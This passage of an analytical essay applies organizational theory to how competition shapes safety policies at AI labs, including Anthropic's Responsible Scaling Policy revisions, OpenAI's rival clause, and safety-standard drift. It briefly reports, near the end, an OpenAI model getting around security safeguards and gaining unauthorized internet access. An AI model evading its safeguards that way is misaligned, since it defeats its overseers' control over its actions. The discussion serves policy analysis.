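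If the managers compare revenue with the previous year's, they have no shortfall, and the theory predicts little change in safety work. If they compare revenue growth with Anthropic's, or with forecasts they gave investors, they probably have one. The equation uses only past results, so it would miss a shortfall against a forecast. Luo and Shinkle note that some firms look ahead when they set goals, and a company that has promised to buy computing power for years to come can hardly avoid doing so.

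The theory predicts that OpenAI will first respond to a shortfall, in the winter of 2026–27, by changing prices, advertising, sales to businesses and features that bring users back. If revenue stays flat into the summer, it predicts that managers will take computing power from long-term safety research and press for shorter testing before releases. Shortening the testing would be harder than taking the computing power, because the foundation's safety committee can halt a release. OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers on October 9, days after the flat period began, which is too early for the dismissals to count as the result of a long and unsuccessful search.

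The prediction changes if investors become reluctant to cover the losses and managers start to worry about survival. Airlines in that position did more about safety after an accident. But passengers and regulators can quickly put an unsafe airline out of business, and nobody knows whether a serious accident would put an AI lab out of business too. For OpenAI to respond as those airlines did, its managers would have to believe that an accident could end the company. If they think running out of money is the greater danger, the same reasoning predicts that they will put revenue ahead of safety.

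### Choosing the comparison group

An easy mistake is to choose the comparison group after seeing what the lab did. In the invented example, the lab has 95 million users, 25 million fewer than one rival and 15 million more than another. If the lab shortens its safety tests, an analyst can point to the larger rival and call the cut a response to a shortfall. If it leaves the tests alone, the analyst can just as easily point to the smaller rival and say there was no shortfall.

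The choice of comparison group affects how a firm responds to a shortfall as well as the shortfall's size. Blettner, a management researcher at Simon Fraser University, argues from a meta-analysis that firms choose comparison groups for different motives, such as assessing themselves accurately or improving, and that their responses depend on the motive. Managers can also change the group to flatter themselves. Greve describes research in which people who could choose among several goals or aspiration levels interpreted poor results favorably and did nothing. A lab's managers might therefore compare the lab with Google in November and with last year's figures in January, and an analyst would need dated evidence of the switch.

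The evidence for December 2025 is fairly good, because the memo responded to Google and the press reported it within days. For the plateau, an analyst should record the comparison now, from investor documents or staff memos written before the spring of 2027, along with the size of the shortfall and the safety measures expected to change. Useful measures would include the safety teams' share of computing power and the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it.

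## How rivals' conduct changes a lab's safety rules

A lab's safety policy is a standard operating procedure. It lists the tests that staff run on a new model and the safeguards that each result calls for, so that staff don't have to debate them again before every release. If rivals do little about safety, a lab may see that as a reason to change these rules. Cyert and March's formula for adjusting goals can describe this process if the goal is a level of safety instead of sales, although they never used it that way.

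Suppose a lab tests each new model for 60 days before release, while its rivals test for 20. When managers revise the standard, they weight the old standard at 0.5, the lab's own last result at 0.2 and the rivals' result at 0.3. The lab always meets its standard exactly, so its last result is also 60 days.

new standard = 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 days

The next two revisions lower the standard to 39.6 and then 33.7 days. Each revision closes 30 percent of the remaining gap to 20 days, so the standard approaches that figure even though nobody at the lab decides that 20 days is enough. After every revision, managers can truthfully report that the lab meets its standard and tests for longer than its rivals. The standard falls faster if the lab misses it. If the lab had tested for only 40 days in the first round, the new standard would have been 44 days instead of 48.

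By the same arithmetic, if rivals were at 90 days, the lab's first revision would raise its standard to 69 days. A legal minimum of 45 days would keep the standard from falling below that level. If the minimum also forced rivals up from 20 days to 45, the lab's first revision would lower its standard only to 55.5 days.

The example assumes that lax rivals lower a lab's standard as easily as strict rivals raise it. A written policy may treat the two cases differently, as Anthropic's does.

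### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". In effect, the company promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, though it had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

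One early change fits the formula without reference to rivals. The policy originally required a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy updates that it once finished a round three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. That may be a good reason, but the change also moved the standard toward what the company had found it could do.

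Anthropic changed its commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The new version separates the plans Anthropic expects to achieve regardless of other companies from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix covers three situations in which competitors' conduct creates a commitment.

| Situation | Condition | Commitment |
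|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that all competitors who have or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
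| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model is, roughly, one that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

The appendix has no row for a close race in which one rival has weak safeguards, so it doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything in that situation. Strict rivals can therefore raise Anthropic's standard, as in the testing example, but lax ones release the company from a promise to wait rather than gradually lowering its standard. Anthropic's own plans stay in place, including its plan to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now.

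Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in place by July 2026, keeps all three situations and includes a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic introduced that point in April and called it a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The statement does not require the company to do so.

### The argument over version 3.0

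Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful lab paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful lab would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

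That concession fits poorly with Cyert and March's theory. Their formula uses what rivals have already done, and they expected managers to avoid forecasts where they could, but this company rewrote its main safety rule because of what its rivals might do later.

An internal difficulty may also have contributed to the change. Two weeks before the new version, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have brought further obligations under the old policy. The company had noted the same difficulty with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, so it had time to anticipate the problem. The timing is consistent with a firm changing a rule as it gets close to breaking it, but doesn't show that this was the motive.

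Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI included the new version in a list of criticisms of Anthropic in October 2026. He objected that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organization GovAI, raises the possibility that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This would be the same process as in the testing example, with Anthropic as one of the rivals that other labs watch.

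GovAI would nonetheless rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't keep. Much of the disagreement is about whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise once doing so hurt its business. If Anthropic would have broken it, the public lost little and gained a more accurate account of what to expect, but if Anthropic would have kept it, the company gave up a real restraint to guard against a problem it hadn't yet faced.

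In place of the promise, Anthropic took on duties to report and submit to review:

- It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.
- If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.
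- An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information from the public version. Since April 2026, the trust has had to approve the choice of reviewer and can also ask for a review itself.
- About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether the results were safe.

The approval rule is the most relevant to rivals. Under it, executives who want to argue that a model adds little danger because other labs' models are already dangerous have to persuade people who can refuse approval. But GovAI points out that much of the system still relies on Anthropic's account of itself. In July the company also reduced the minimum audience for unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information.

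Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and says it will try not to weaken them merely because it can't achieve them. This is a promise to resist the kind of drift the formula describes, and outsiders can check it because the company archives its old goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished one of them, an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards, on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Finishing that goal comfortably is little evidence of what Anthropic will do when it is about to miss one.

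### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for models that could cause severe harm. The April 2025 version, which OpenAI may have revised since, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

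OpenAI's clause is closer to the testing example than Anthropic's appendix is, because a rival's actual conduct triggers the change. The new standard has to lie between OpenAI's old one and the rival's. If every lab obeyed such a clause, no two labs could keep lowering each other's standards indefinitely, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But one lab without the clause could still lead the rest to lower their standards almost to its own level.

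Strict practices can spread as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes this happening through recruitment. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This would make sense in a coalition where scarce researchers have bargaining power, but Amodei gives no figures and has an interest in the claim. Competition also pushes the other way. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei saying that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

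### Agreements that make rivals predictable

Uncertainty avoidance can lead firms to agree on common rules with their rivals, whose next moves then become easier to predict. Cyert and March called the result a negotiated environment and gave industry conventions and standard practices as examples. Rivals can make such agreements even if they dislike each other or disagree about the risks.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence looks like such an arrangement. It is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company can now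 expect its main American rivals to bear some of the same costs at about the same time, and can easily see whether they have hired an auditor.

The companies may have signed for other reasons, such as staying on good terms with the administration or heading off a stricter law. Evidence from after January will be more useful. If the theory is right, labs with stricter controls will come to treat the minimum as a target and gradually relax their controls toward it. Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" so that states can go further (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). A floor limits how far standards can fall, but companies above it may still lower theirs.

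### The race as a rational choice

Economists can explain falling safety standards without assuming that firms follow routines or satisfice. In one recent model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of finishing first but raises the risk of catastrophe, because less is left for safety. Each firm chooses the best split given what the others are doing.

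When more firms share the same total industry resources, they collectively put more into speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if one of them succeeds. One possible reason is that the same percentage increase in speed raises a firm's chance of winning proportionally more in a crowded race, which gives the firm more reason to move resources from safety to speed. In a hypothetical race where each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, if one of two equal firms becomes 10 percent faster, its chance rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, a relative gain of about 5 percent. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10 to 10.9 percent, a relative gain of about 9 percent.

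In the model, a firm can also expect to benefit from achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) if the number of firms is below a critical number. Above that number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of success is negative, presumably because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them too. Giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of AGI, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can all help in some circumstances. The accord is no evidence for Cyert and March's theory over this model, since rational firms would also value a way to commit themselves.

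Another argument does not depend on how managers reason. Frontier models cost so much to train that a lab which gives up profit for safety will run short of money and fall behind. Only labs that behave like profit maximizers will remain at the frontier, even if nobody in them calculates how to maximize profit. Cyert and March replied that real markets, especially those with few sellers, leave firms some discretion. A firm with slack can pursue other goals for years before competition hurts it.

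Amodei's list of nine costly safety decisions partly supports that reply. He says Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but withheld them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He estimates that the wait probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic remained at the frontier, so a four-month delay was evidently short enough, but a year might be too long. In October the company said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, could nearly match Mythos at exploiting security flaws. If caution attracts good researchers, as Amodei believes, some of these decisions may also have been more profitable than they looked.

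### Four companies under competitive pressure

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct study of competition and oversight at AI companies. It is a qualitative comparison of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, based on company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work. Frimpong coded these documents by hand for each company's ethics structures, those structures' authority over decisions, competitive pressure, staff's ability to escalate concerns, and the outcome.

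Frimpong concluded that the visible policies and review bodies at all four companies had less influence than their prominence suggested. Frimpong calls this ethics suppression, meaning that oversight exists on paper but has little effect on decisions. Shorter development cycles leave less time for review, advisory teams can't stop a launch, and responsibility is scattered across departments.

This resembles what Cyert and March would expect of a firm that divides conflicting goals among its units. But Frimpong worked alone, using public documents and no interviews or internal records, and chose companies that already had documented controversies and faced strong competition. Without a company under less pressure for comparison, the study can't show that competition weakened the oversight. At Google, for example, the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell left in disputed circumstances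 in December 2020 and February 2021, well before ChatGPT intensified the race. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treated the company as an example of the risk, so it is hard to say what would have counted against the conclusion.

### Telling the explanations apart

Both explanations predict that competition can reduce safety, so a weaker rule isn't evidence for one over the other. They make different predictions about when the rule changes and by how much.

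| What to observe | Cyert and March | Rational race |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a target | A lab loosens rules mainly when it is missing a target | A lab loosens rules whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost |
| Timing | Changes lag behind incidents and rivals' moves | Changes come as soon as managers can foresee a reason |
| Closeness to existing practice | Managers edit the rules they have | Managers change as much as the new calculation requires |

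None of these is decisive alone. Rational managers may wait for better information, and rewriting a policy takes time and money, so they too may prefer small edits.

The record so far only partly fits Cyert and March's theory. They would predict that labs react to feedback, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Anthropic also reacted to feedback when it lengthened its testing interval after a late round of tests. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy fits the theory less well because Anthropic called it a comprehensive rewrite and justified it by a situation that hadn't arisen, although the new version kept existing protections.

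Anthropic's latest delay is harder to classify. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next models from November to at least January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the software that detects misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 technical staff, including senior leaders of capabilities research, were moving to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. But it came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its own research, so the company may have been responding to a limit it had set itself.

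Anthropic was probably more cautious than its appendix on competitors required. Amodei wrote that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to show that Anthropic is safely in the lead, and there is no sign of strong evidence that every rival has contained the risk. An analyst who read only the written rule would have predicted less caution.

Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January. If the company resumes training after reaching goals it wrote down beforehand, that would support an explanation based on targets. If it resumes without meeting them, soon after a rival releases a stronger model, the race becomes the better explanation, though falling behind that rival commercially could lead to the same decision. To tell whether the race or the commercial shortfall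 was the cause, an analyst would need to know whether Anthropic was meeting its revenue and user targets at the time.
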